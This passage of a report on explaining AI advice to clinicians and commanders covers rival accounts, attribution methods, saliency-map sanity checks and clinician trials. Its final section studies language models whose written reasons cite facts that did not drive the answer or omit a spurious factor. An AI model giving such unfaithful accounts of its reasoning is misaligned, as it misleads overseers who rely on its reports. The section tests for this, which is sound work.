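| The same evidence without the prediction | 0.30 | 54% | 41% |
| The evidence on all three prices, without a prediction | 0.27 | 53% | 24% |

People who saw the evidence on all three prices did significantly better than either other group and took no longer. They could also see when the evidence for two prices was about equally strong. But for one expensive house, the evidence pointed strongly but wrongly to a medium price, and everyone who saw it and had to explain their choice chose medium.

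A second experiment found no benefit from giving people evidence for and against. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, had 375 people estimate how likely it was that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. People who could open the evidence had an average error score of 0.23, compared with 0.20 for people with no help and 0.17 for people who saw only the AI's estimate. These differences were not statistically significant. Only 57 of the 91 people who had to click to see the evidence looked at it for all four strangers.

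Neither experiment tested rival accounts of the kind that experts build. Both presented the evidence as a list of inputs, each counting for or against an answer, without assumptions or a story to connect them. Someone told that a university degree counts towards a high income and part-time work counts against it still has to work out what sort of life would include both.

The newest test looked at how much evidence people required before saying yes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. They measured each person's threshold with a formula from signal detection theory:

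$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

Here H is the share of real themes the person spotted, F is the share of absent themes she wrongly accepted, and Z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A lower c means she needs less evidence to say a theme is present.

Two people can be equally accurate with very different thresholds. Suppose that 50 of 100 aircraft on radar are hostile. One commander correctly identifies 40 of them and wrongly calls 10 harmless aircraft hostile. Another identifies 45 and wrongly calls 15 hostile. Both are right 80 times, but c is 0 for the first and about −0.38 for the second, who puts five more harmless aircraft in danger.

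In the experiment, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with having no AI, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. People who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people without AI. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but it wasn't clearly harmful, because the baseline threshold of 1.16 was very cautious. They found that people who knew more about the task were just as susceptible to the shift. The participants were members of the public who did online studies, though, so this finding is weak evidence about professionals.

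A language model can also respond to a person's reasoning in ordinary prose. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compared a model that suggested decisions with one that gave feedback on the user's reasoning and built on that reasoning. The feedback generally made people more reflective and led to better outcomes, while the suggestions took less effort and gave people new ideas.

### The case for keeping the recommendation

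Those new ideas matter because a user can only ask for evidence about possibilities she has thought of. If the doctor never considers that the infection is inflaming the man's lungs, and the system waits for her hypotheses, she may spend her five minutes comparing two wrong ones. Miller's skin-lesion example avoids this by listing the likely diagnoses. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Zheng, Miller and colleagues, 2025) goes further, presenting a skin cancer prototype in which the AI can also propose and revise hypotheses.

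Exploring evidence without a recommendation also takes longer. Benk and Miller's participants took 48.5 seconds per puzzle this way, compared with 28.9 when they saw only a recommendation. Miller would reserve his approach for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where people have time to explore. The trauma clinicians in Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment had very little time. Recommendations helped them most clearly in borderline cases, where rival accounts might seem most useful. In those cases, the odds of a correct decision with recommendations were 2.23 times the odds without AI (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 3.87), even though the researchers had put all the wrong recommendations there. The display without recommendations made no significant difference in those cases. One emergency physician valued even a wrong recommendation because it "forces me to stop and think".

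A commander may also have too much to do. Most of the errors TADMUS researchers recorded in early tests were omissions by overloaded officers, such as failing to take defensive measures. Evidence about one contact would not have reminded them of another. The response manager named each action and showed how far away the contact was, so the officers could see why it was time to act. Hutchins and colleagues contrast this with a display that gives only the command.

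The last argument is that the AI may simply be better at the task. In the house-price experiment, replacing the recommendation with evidence on every price reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 percentage points but increased disagreement with right ones by 6.6. If those rates stayed the same, the benefits and costs would be equal when the AI's accuracy, a, satisfied:

$$(1-a) \times 20.6 = a \times 6.6, \quad \text{so} \quad a = \frac{20.6}{27.2} \approx 0.76$$

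With a more accurate AI, removing the recommendation would do more harm than good. The true accuracy threshold is probably lower, since a person who rejects a wrong prediction can still choose another wrong price. It would be higher if following bad advice did much more damage than rejecting good advice, as when the advice is to shoot.

Together, these arguments support keeping the recommendation in most urgent work and adding a fair account of the main alternative when the cues conflict. Adding the alternative may not remove the recommendation's influence. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who saw a recommendation and could explore alternatives had a threshold 0.21 lower than that of people without AI, and about the same as that of people who saw only the recommendation.

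### One radar contact, described fairly and unfairly

In an invented example, a warship detects an aircraft approaching from an airfield that fighters and airliners share. The aircraft is descending at 380 knots, six miles outside the airliner corridor. It is transmitting a civilian identification code but hasn't answered two radio warnings. The AI system recommends treating the aircraft as hostile and shows the commander two accounts of the situation.

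| Account | Evidence for | Evidence against | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A military aircraft preparing to attack | It is descending towards the ship, outside the corridor, and hasn't answered | It is sending a civilian code, is slow for an attack and isn't using a targeting radar | It is armed, its code is false and its pilot will switch on the radar late |
| An airliner off its usual route | It is sending a civilian code, is flying at a normal speed for an airliner and isn't using a targeting radar | It is outside the corridor and hasn't answered | Its crew went round a storm, aren't listening on the warning frequency and are descending to an airport beyond the ship |

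The commander can use the assumptions to decide what to check. A weather map would show whether there is a storm, and civilian air traffic control could call the crew on the frequency they normally use. If there is time, a friendly aircraft could look for weapons. She can't determine which account is right from the table alone, even by counting the entries, since a civilian code may outweigh two weaker signs on the other side.

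Now suppose the system describes the second account as "an airliner on a normal flight". The evidence against it is the same, but the assumptions are now that the ship's radar has misplaced the aircraft by six miles and that all the aircraft's radios have failed. The airliner account has become a straw man that nobody who knew about airliners would defend, though the table still looks balanced because every column has something in it.

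The weight of evidence, which Le and colleagues used to generate their evidence, shows how much damage this does. It compares how likely a cue x is if a hypothesis h is true with how likely it is otherwise:

$$\text{weight of evidence} = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

A straw man makes the number on the bottom too small. These are invented probabilities of seeing each cue:

| Cue | If it is attacking | If it is an airliner, allowing for detours and missed calls | If it is an airliner on a normal flight |
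|---|---|---|---|
| No answer to two warnings | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Six miles outside the corridor | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Civilian code | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| No targeting radar | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the logs is the same as multiplying the ratios, if we treat the cues as independent. The results for the fair account and the straw man are:

$$3 \times 3 \times \tfrac{1}{9} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad\qquad 18 \times 30 \times \tfrac{1}{9} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 30$$

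The evidence favours an airliner by two to one if the commander uses the fair account, but an attack by 30 to one if she uses the straw man. Suppose also that 20 airliners fly through the area for every attacking aircraft. The overall odds are then 40 to one for an airliner with the fair account and three to two for an attack with the straw man, even though the radar data are identical.

Leaving out an account can have a similar effect, because a commander who sees only two may take every weakness in one as support for the other. The navy's basis-for-assessment module worked with a fixed set of possible conclusions, but this contact might be an unarmed military plane sent to photograph the ship. That would explain its silence and position without assuming a storm or a missed call, although its civilian code would still have to be false.

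A system that writes the case for its own recommendation may easily write a weak case for the alternative, and a commander in a hurry is unlikely to notice. To check for this, a designer can ask an air traffic controller to write the airliner account without seeing the AI's version, then compare the two. The designer can also test the system on past incidents in which the less favoured account turned out to be true, giving it only what people knew at the time and checking whether its table includes what actually happened. If the airliners in those cases had often gone round storms and the tables never mentioned storms, the commander has been comparing the AI's reading with an unfairly weak alternative.

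## Using saliency maps and feature attributions

A feature attribution takes a designer much less work than a fair description of a rival account, which requires an air traffic controller, records of past incidents and a lot of time. Software can calculate an attribution for almost any model, and the designer doesn't have to interview anybody. Researchers who build models to predict the risks of heart surgery now routinely report attributions, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review from August 2026.

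If the model's inputs are the pixels of a scan or the pieces on a game board, software can draw the attributions over the scan or board as a saliency map, which marks the parts that most affected the output.

### How software calculates the numbers

The simplest method uses the gradient, which is the slope of the model's output as one input changes and the others stay the same:

$$\text{saliency of input } i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

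Here f is the model's score for an answer and xᵢ is the value of input i. If the score were 0.3 times the litres of oxygen plus 0.1 times the litres of fluid, the gradients would be 0.3 and 0.1 for every patient. In most models, the gradients differ from patient to patient. For a scan, software calculates a gradient for each pixel and colours the pixels with the steepest gradients brightest. A variant called SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps, which makes the result less speckled.

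A gradient describes only a very small change. Shapley values compare the output when the model has an input with the output when it doesn't. They come from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's answer to a problem about dividing a joint profit fairly among partners. What an input adds can depend on which inputs the model already has, so the method averages over every order in which someone could add them. *Advancing biomedical data analytics using explainable neural network-based learning model*, which applies the method to diagnosing brain diseases, gives the formula for input i as:

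$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all inputs, S is any group of inputs without i, and v(S) is the model's output given only that group. The bracketed term is how much the output changes when i is added to the group. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly that group comes before i.

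Most models can't run with inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps with baseline values, such as those of other patients. It also can't try every group of inputs, because a model with 40 inputs has about a trillion groups. Programs such as SHAP, the best-known tool, therefore estimate the attributions.

### Two models with the same values

Suppose the AI advising the intensive-care doctor relies on only two signs, the man's rising need for oxygen and urine output that hasn't increased. Both are present at 22:00. One version of the model recommends stopping the fluids only if both signs are present, and another recommends it if either is. Each version outputs 1 for "stop" and 0 for "carry on", and the baseline is a patient with neither sign.

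With two inputs there are two possible orders, so each counts for half. In the version that needs both signs, the oxygen sign adds nothing if it comes first and everything if it comes second:

$$\phi_{\text{oxygen}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) = 0.5$$

In the version that needs only one, the oxygen sign adds everything if it comes first and nothing if it comes second:

$$\phi_{\text{oxygen}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = 0.5$$

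The urine sign also gets 0.5 in both versions, so the doctor would see the same two equal bars whichever version the hospital had bought.

Now a nurse mentions that she turned the oxygen up before moving the man and forgot to turn it down. She lowers it, and he is fine on 2 litres. The oxygen sign has cleared, and the two versions no longer agree:

| Signs still present | Version that needs both | Version that needs either |
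|---|---|---|
| Both | Stop the fluids | Stop the fluids |
| Only the oxygen sign | Carry on | Stop the fluids |
| Only the urine sign | Carry on | Stop the fluids |
| Neither | Carry on | Carry on |

The doctor needed this table at 22:00 because it shows what would undermine the advice, and therefore what is worth checking before she acts. If the advice depends on both signs, one phone call to the nurse could settle the matter, but if either sign is enough to produce it, she would also have to find another explanation for the urine sign.

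The software calculates the two bars from values already in the record, so they also can't include anything about the future, such as the expectancy that his oxygen need will stop rising by 23:00. A designer has to get that from another source, for example the cue table.

The match between the two versions depends on the baseline. If the software instead compares the man with a group of patients in which all four combinations of signs are equally common, each sign gets 0.375 in the version that needs both signs and 0.125 in the version that needs only one. A doctor who saw 0.125 still couldn't tell that either sign is enough, and would more likely conclude that neither mattered much.

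Gradients do differ between the two versions. If a and b represent the two signs, each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), the first version's score can be written as ab and the second's as a + b − ab. With both signs present, each gradient is 1 in the first version and 0 in the second. The zeros are correct, because a small change in one sign makes no difference while the other is present, but they could mislead someone into thinking the model ignores both signs. The integrated gradients method handles such flat spots by averaging the slope along a path from the baseline to the patient, which brings every value back to 0.5 in both versions.

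Another remedy is to calculate an interaction value for each pair of inputs, which measures their joint effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. The value is 1 for the version that needs both signs and −1 for the version that needs either. An engineer can use these values, but a model with 40 inputs has 780 pairs. It would be enough to tell the doctor that the advice holds only while both signs are present.

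### Whether the numbers are right

A saliency map can look convincing without depending much on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for this. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and redrew the map. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them. If a map depends on what the network has learned, it should change a great deal in both tests.

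Plain gradients passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions using one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation, which keeps only the positive parts of the signal passed back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers scrambled, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The pattern of positive and negative values in its map broke down almost at once, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture after the researchers had scrambled several parts of the network.

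Other researchers have disputed the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) offers a version with images that combine several objects or parts of objects, so that the features relevant to each answer are in different places. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that guided backpropagation passes that version. It also extends the original tests to programs that locate objects and finds at least one whose maps pass. The results seem to depend on the method, the model and the images together, so a designer should run the tests on the system she plans to use. Passing is a minimal requirement, because it shows only that the map depends on the model.

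Shapley values have a different problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the output being explained and the baseline output. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if it treats each input on its own whenever the model does. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties, which is one reason people trust them.

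People often use these values to answer "what if" questions, such as whether raising an input would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for models about as flexible as an ordinary neural network, no way of reading the values can guarantee a better answer than guessing:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour in question when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when the model doesn't. Both are calculated for the least favourable model. A coin toss scores 0.5 on each, which already reaches the limit.

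Suppose a model adds up a separate score for each input to decide whether to recommend raising the vasopressor. The score for heart rate climbs up to 120 beats a minute, then falls because a very fast heart may have a rhythm problem. A patient at 130 scores 0.7 for heart rate and the average across patients is 0.4, so the Shapley value for heart rate is the difference, +0.3. A doctor who sees that positive value might expect a still faster heart to strengthen the advice, but at 140 the score drops to 0.6.

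The theorem is about the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each. They used the attributions to judge which way to move an input and whether the output was sensitive to it. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing on both tasks. Plain gradients and some other local methods could do better on simple tables of data, but no method they tested did better on images.

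The values still correctly divide the gap between this patient's output and the baseline. In a linear model, they also give correct answers to "what if" questions. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again, as many times as the question requires. In the example of the two signs, running the model twice, with a different sign cleared in a copy of the record each time, would have shown the doctor how each change affected the output, which the equal bars did not show.

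Feature attributions also can't establish what causes an outcome, however much the method improves. *Interpretable machine learning for early prediction of sepsis-induced coagulopathy* reports that a lactate level of 2.22 or more pushed its model towards predicting a clotting disorder, but cautions that this describes the model's output and is not a causal explanation. A doctor therefore can't conclude that lowering lactate would protect the patient's clotting.

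### Trials with clinicians

Experts might still benefit from an imperfect attribution. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) report the most realistic test so far. They put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a bedside chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor before and after seeing an AI's advice. The researchers had made up the advice, and for two of the six patients the recommended doses were dangerously high or low.

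The screen showed four explanations at once beside each recommendation. One listed the five most important inputs. The others gave the predicted change in the risk of death, the three past cases that had most influenced the AI, and how much better the AI rated its advice than the alternatives.

The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. If we include cases where they asked for a senior opinion, 92% of the unsafe recommendations would probably have been stopped. The physicians did well, but this is weak evidence about the explanations, because nobody saw the advice without them. The unsafe doses were also extreme enough that an experienced doctor might have recognised them as wrong without an explanation.

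Eye tracking gives some support to that reading. The trackers worked for 19 of the physicians. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that these physicians looked at the AI screen 37% more when the advice was unsafe, mostly at the recommendation itself. Each explanation got an average of 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. The researchers describe this as no clear increase, but it is a rise of a quarter, and they acknowledge that they had too few people to tell whether it was real.

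The physicians rated the past cases the least useful of the four explanations, at 1.4 out of 4. But after adjusting for the space each explanation took up on the screen, they looked at the past cases the most and the list of important inputs the least. A designer who only asked them which explanation to remove might have removed the one they looked at most.

A systematic review from May 2026, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, judged only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, to have a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI's prediction, then with a SmoothGrad map as well. The prediction raised their accuracy significantly. Adding the map brought a small further gain that wasn't significant and may have come from another look at the scan, since the map always came last. A smaller study, *Explainable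 deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, had eight clinicians choose insulin doses for 40 patients and found a slight improvement that wasn't significant. With only eight clinicians, it could easily have missed a useful effect.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports the earlier trial closest to the intensive-care doctor's problem. In the trial, 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients, in written cases on a computer. For some patients, the doctor saw only the record. For others, the doctor also saw either the doses other doctors had given, the AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with a list of five important inputs.

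When doctors saw the AI's doses, they changed the fluid rate by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with when they saw the record alone. When they also saw the list of inputs, the change was 85 ml. The change in vasopressor dose was the same with or without the list. Doctors rated the usefulness of the lists at about 2 out of 5, and those who gave higher ratings didn't follow the advice any more closely. Doctors spent about as long on a patient with the list as without it, so they may not have studied it much.

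Two features of this trial limit what a designer can learn from it. There was no agreed right dose, so Nagendran and colleagues measured how much doctors changed their doses, not whether the doses improved. An explanation that led doctors to follow good advice more and bad advice less could have left the average change the same. The lists also didn't use Shapley values. The AI sorted patients into 750 groups, and each list gave the five inputs on which the patient was closest to the group average. These inputs resemble the typical features that had no observed influence on the fellows in Sivaraman and colleagues' think-aloud study. The two null results are consistent, but both concern one rather weak kind of explanation.

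Sarah Jabbour and colleagues' randomised trial, published in JAMA in 2023, used questions that had right answers. They gave hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases with chest X-rays and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The explanations were images marking the parts of the X-ray that led to the prediction. For some cases, the researchers used a deliberately biased AI.

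This table compares the results with those for the neurosurgeons. The figures for Jabbour's trial combine the accuracy changes that Healthcare Dive reports with the baseline of about 73% in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

| Readers | No AI | AI alone | AI with marked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Hospital clinicians, ordinary AI | 73% | 76% | 77% |
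| Hospital clinicians, biased AI | 73% | 62% | 64% |

The biased AI lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points, and adding explanations recovered only two of those points, which wasn't a significant improvement. The explanations had little effect even though, according to the University of Michigan article, the marked areas showed that the AI was responding to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

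A clinician who sees a bright patch over a rib has to guess what about the rib mattered. She might assume that the map is imprecise and the AI relied on the lung behind it. Jabbour said afterwards that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". The trial didn't test a written statement such as "This prediction comes mostly from thin bones, not from the lungs", but one would probably have been harder to miss, provided someone had checked that it was true.

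### Players and game boards

The most encouraging result for saliency maps comes from chess. *Explain Your Move* (Puri et al., 2020) argues that ordinary maps mark too much of the board, because removing almost any piece changes the value of many moves. Its method marks a piece only if removing it affects the chosen move in particular. Players who saw these maps did better at solving chess puzzles.

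Saliency maps suit chess partly because strong players already think in terms of pieces, so a player who sees a knight and a rook highlighted can often reconstruct the tactic. A chess puzzle also has a solution, so a map of the pieces behind the right move is partly a hint. A commander using a saliency map to decide whether to trust a move that may be wrong has a harder task.

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) compared saliency maps with reward decomposition, which splits an expected result into gains and losses. The researchers built a simple war game in which an AI-controlled tank chose what to attack, and recruited 124 students who had never studied AI. The students predicted each of the AI's 14 decisions before seeing it, and afterwards saw saliency maps, bars showing the reward decomposition, both or neither.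 At the end they described how the AI worked.

The researchers made the maps by changing one thing on the board at a time. They removed a tank, turned a friend into an enemy or altered a fort's health, then measured how much the AI's expected reward changed. The reward bars came from the AI itself, which had learned to predict six kinds of reward separately and add them up:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

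Q is the total reward the AI expects from taking action a in situation s. Each term on the right is the part of that total that comes from one kind of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly city.

Anderson and colleagues found that students who saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the AI significantly better than those who saw neither. The difference between everyone who saw reward bars and everyone who didn't was also significant (p = 0.01), but the same comparison for saliency maps was not (p = 0.09).

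The two formats also helped people notice different things. The AI ignored enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to attack, even when one was threatening a friendly city. This baffled most students. None of the six kinds of reward was for destroying a tank, and students who had seen the bars were more likely to work out that this was why. In Klein's terms, the bars showed them the AI's goals. The maps seemed to help students notice that the AI attacked recklessly when it was about to die. Of the 15 students who mentioned such changes in its behaviour, ten had seen maps.

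More explanation didn't always help students predict what the AI would do. At three of the 14 decisions, students who saw both the saliency maps and the reward bars made the worst predictions, and those who saw neither made the best. One student with both tried to weigh the tank's health, whether each target was a friend, and the enemies' health, and predicted wrongly. Another student, who had neither, correctly guessed that the AI would attack the weakest enemy. Students also found the reward bars more mentally demanding than the maps.

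The participants were students learning an unfamiliar game, not officers deciding whether to take an AI's advice. Still, a saliency map won't show that an AI was trained to keep patients alive for 90 days rather than to protect their kidneys, and an intensive-care doctor would probably want to know that.

### Weights and rules

The two equal bars didn't show how the signs combined. A rule such as "Stop the fluids if his oxygen need is rising and his urine has not picked up" makes it clear that both signs count. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested whether people also reason better with rules.

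The researchers trained AI models to sort wines by quality and mushrooms by whether they were edible, using six measurements for each, and hid the labels so that participants couldn't rely on knowledge of wine. One group saw weights, which are numbers to multiply the measurements by before adding them up. Another saw rules in the form of a small decision tree, and a third saw a mixture. Unlike Shapley values, these explanations were the same for every case. The 340 participants first predicted the AI's answer for 40 cases. For another 40, they changed one measurement to try to reverse the AI's answer. The doctor faces this second task when a sign clears.

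| Task | Correct with weights | Correct with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the answer for a mushroom, explanation on screen | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Predict the answer for a wine, explanation from memory | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Change one measurement to reverse the answer for a wine | 43.6% | 26.8% |

Rules worked better for mushrooms, where the effect of one measurement depended more on the others, as with the doctor's two signs. But people struggled to remember the rules, and when the tree disappeared from the screen, their accuracy fell to 63.9% for both mushrooms and wines. People who had learned the weights did about as well after the weights disappeared as before.

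Interviews with 24 students suggest why. Some tried to do the arithmetic, and one gave up on close cases because "the exact math involved is too complicated for me". Others ignored the numbers and remembered only which measurements pushed which way. That rough impression is easy to remember, but it leaves out whether the AI requires two conditions together or just one of them. A doctor who learns how an AI behaves from attributions may therefore misunderstand how it combines measurements.

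The last row of the table shows that simply replacing numbers with rules can make an explanation less useful. People trying to reverse the AI's answer for a wine succeeded in fewer than half of their attempts with weights, and in only about a quarter with rules. The decision tree was a simplified copy of the AI, so a change that crossed a threshold in the tree often didn't cross the corresponding one in the AI. Many people also seem to have just repeated an earlier change.

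Software can generate a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the output, so users don't have to find it themselves. An example is "The advice would be to continue if he needed less than 4 litres of oxygen". *Prescribing a dose of transparency* showed heart specialists and their colleagues this format alongside Shapley values and anchors, which state conditions under which the model reaches its prediction. In the imaging review's strongest comparison, 118 non-experts understood counterfactual images better than two kinds of attribution, and were more satisfied with them.

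Bin Rawshan and colleagues turned away another 300 people from their study because they failed a simple test of whether they had understood the screen. That was nearly half of those who tried, and they had just been through a tutorial. Clinicians and officers might do better, but designers should not assume that people will understand a new kind of chart without help.

### The formats compared

The costs in this table are rough judgments except where it names a study. Each of them assumes a well-made example.

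| Format | What it shows | The expert's question | Cost to read | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues | A few signs and the readings behind them | What kind of situation is this? | Seconds | Repeats what she knows, or draws her to the wrong sign |
| Expectancy | A sign, a deadline and a response | How will I find out if this is wrong? | One line now and a check later | The sign would have appeared anyway |
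| Mental simulation | The plan step by step, with its weakest stage | Where could this go wrong? | Up to a few minutes | A smooth story persuades her, or the simulator leaves something out |
| Rival accounts | Evidence and assumptions for each reading | What else could this be? | High: exploring evidence takes longer than reading a recommendation (Benk and Miller) | The alternative is a straw man or is missing |
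| Reward decomposition | Expected gains and losses by type | What is the AI trying to achieve? | Higher than a saliency map (Anderson and colleagues) | Gives no order of events |
| Rule or counterfactual | The conditions that produce or reverse the advice | What would change the advice? | Low if short, but hard to remember | Simplifies the model too much, or names a change that can't happen |
| Saliency map | The parts of an image or board that affected the output | Where did the model get this? | A glance to see, longer to interpret | Marks a place without showing what mattered there |
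| Feature attribution | A number for each input | Which recorded values moved the output? | Seconds for the top few, much longer to combine them | Hides whether signs work together or separately |

The question an explanation format answers is a better guide to choosing it than the time it takes to read. A saliency map won't show a doctor what else could be wrong with her patient, even if she can read it quickly.

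Researchers have tested attributions on experts more directly than the formats in the first four rows, with mostly disappointing results. Designers should be careful about taking this as evidence in favor of the less tested formats, which might also disappoint.

### Finding a model that relies on the wrong thing

Attributions are more useful to the people who build and check a model than to practitioners. In *Leveraging Generative AI for Human Understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) argue that attributions suit validation, debugging and audit, which concern how the model reached its output, while practitioners want to know why the advice makes sense. Their evidence comes from only six nursing staff and six AI experts, but it agrees with the trials.

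In a game study from before 2020, saliency maps helped people who weren't AI experts identify AI players that relied on the wrong part of the screen. As Anderson and colleagues describe it, Greydanus and colleagues added hint pixels to the screen of a video game, and some AI players learned to rely on the hints instead of the game. The maps for these players lit up around the hints and almost nowhere else. Viewers could recognize the problem because they knew a player should focus on the ball or the enemy, and they saw the same error repeatedly.

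Someone checking a hospital's model can look for the same pattern. The system described at the start of this report had learned to recommend stopping fluids whenever a patient had a kidney scan booked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer calculates attributions for 1,000 past patients. The model recommended stopping fluids for 340 of them, and in 310 of those cases the booking is among the top three inputs and ranks above blood pressure. A single patient's chart might not have looked strange, but a pattern across so many patients is hard to dismiss.

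The engineer should then delete the bookings and run the model again. If the advice changes for 290 of the 310, it does depend on the booking. This step matters because Bilodeau and colleagues found that attributions alone are close to guesswork for deciding whether a model is sensitive to an input. They are better for listing inputs to test, although according to the heart-surgery review, different methods can give different lists for the same model.

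An input can matter to the recommendation even if its attribution value is low and deleting it alone has no effect. Suppose the record also has a field for "kidney team informed", which staff fill in whenever they book the scan, and the model recommends stopping if it finds either entry. As in the "either sign" case, the two entries split the credit, so each looks half as important as the booking did alone, and deleting only one doesn't change the recommendation. The engineer has to delete related entries together, and someone who knows how the hospital keeps its records has to identify which ones are related.

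That person will usually be a clinician, because an engineer may not know that a booking is an administrative accident and might take it for a sensible sign of kidney trouble. In the 2023 prescribing trial, several doctors complained that the inputs on the AI's lists didn't seem physiologically plausible. Such a list is an annoyance to a doctor with a patient in front of her. But showing the same doctor a list that combines 300 cases, in an office where she has time to ask questions, could stop the hospital from switching on a faulty model.

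## Checking that the explanation is true to the AI's reasoning

The engineer who deleted the kidney-scan bookings was checking a model that outputs a recommendation and some numbers. Many systems now also write out their reasons, and a language model can write them in whatever form a designer requests. If someone asks it to justify stopping the man's fluids, it will produce three cues, an expectancy with a deadline and a short story about his lungs, but it will probably justify giving him another half litre just as well. A well-formed explanation is therefore no evidence that its contents influenced the recommendation.

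Suppose the doctor reads this explanation at 22:00: "Stop the fluids. His lungs have begun to crackle, his need for oxygen has tripled, and raising his legs made no difference to his pressure." Three things could be wrong with the explanation.

| Failure | In this invented case | Who can find it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong fact | Nobody has raised the man's legs | The doctor, by asking the nurse |
| An unused fact | He does have crackles, but the system would give the same advice without them | An engineer who can run the system on altered records |
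| A missing factor | The advice depends on the scan booking, which the explanation doesn't mention | The same engineer, if someone thinks of testing the booking |

The doctor could confirm every line at the bedside and still not know about the booking. Similarly, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) argues that the reasoning language models write before they answer can contain enough to predict the answer without having helped cause it, or can help cause the answer but leave out something else that mattered.

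### Altering the record

The basic check is for an engineer to copy the patient's record, change a factor the explanation cites, and run the system on the copy. If the explanation cites crackles in the patient's lungs, she has to delete every mention of them, including those in the examination note and the nurse's chart, because a leftover mention could keep the advice the same. She then changes factors the explanation doesn't cite, to see whether any of them also affect the advice.

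*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested cited concepts this way with six language models and 150 medical exam questions. One question describes a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini cited five concepts for its answer, and removing them one at a time changed the answer for three of them. Across all the questions and models, only 23.3% of the cited concepts passed this test. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing a stated reasoning step changed the answer only about 10% of the time.

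The newborn's case shows how easily the check behind these seemingly damning figures can mislead. Two of the three concepts that passed, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are conclusions, not findings in the case as the paper summarises it, so it isn't clear what the researchers removed. When they reworded the question three ways without changing any facts, GPT-4o-mini gave a different answer to one version, so a change in its answer after a deletion may be due to chance.

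A fact can also matter even if deleting it alone changes nothing, as with the two entries for the kidney scan. Bolla and colleagues found that cited concepts mattered less often when the answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%), and they suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts. Another possibility is that the correct answers had more findings supporting them.

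Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper, argue that such tests must allow for random variation between runs and for sensitivity to wording. An engineer can do both by running each version many times and including one that changes only the wording. These are invented counts for the man in septic shock:

| Version of his record | Runs out of 50 that recommend stopping the fluids |
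|---|---|
| Original | 46 |
| Same facts, different wording | 44 |
| No crackles | 45 |
| Oxygen need steady at 2 litres | 31 |
| No crackles, and oxygen need steady | 14 |
| No scan booking | 11 |

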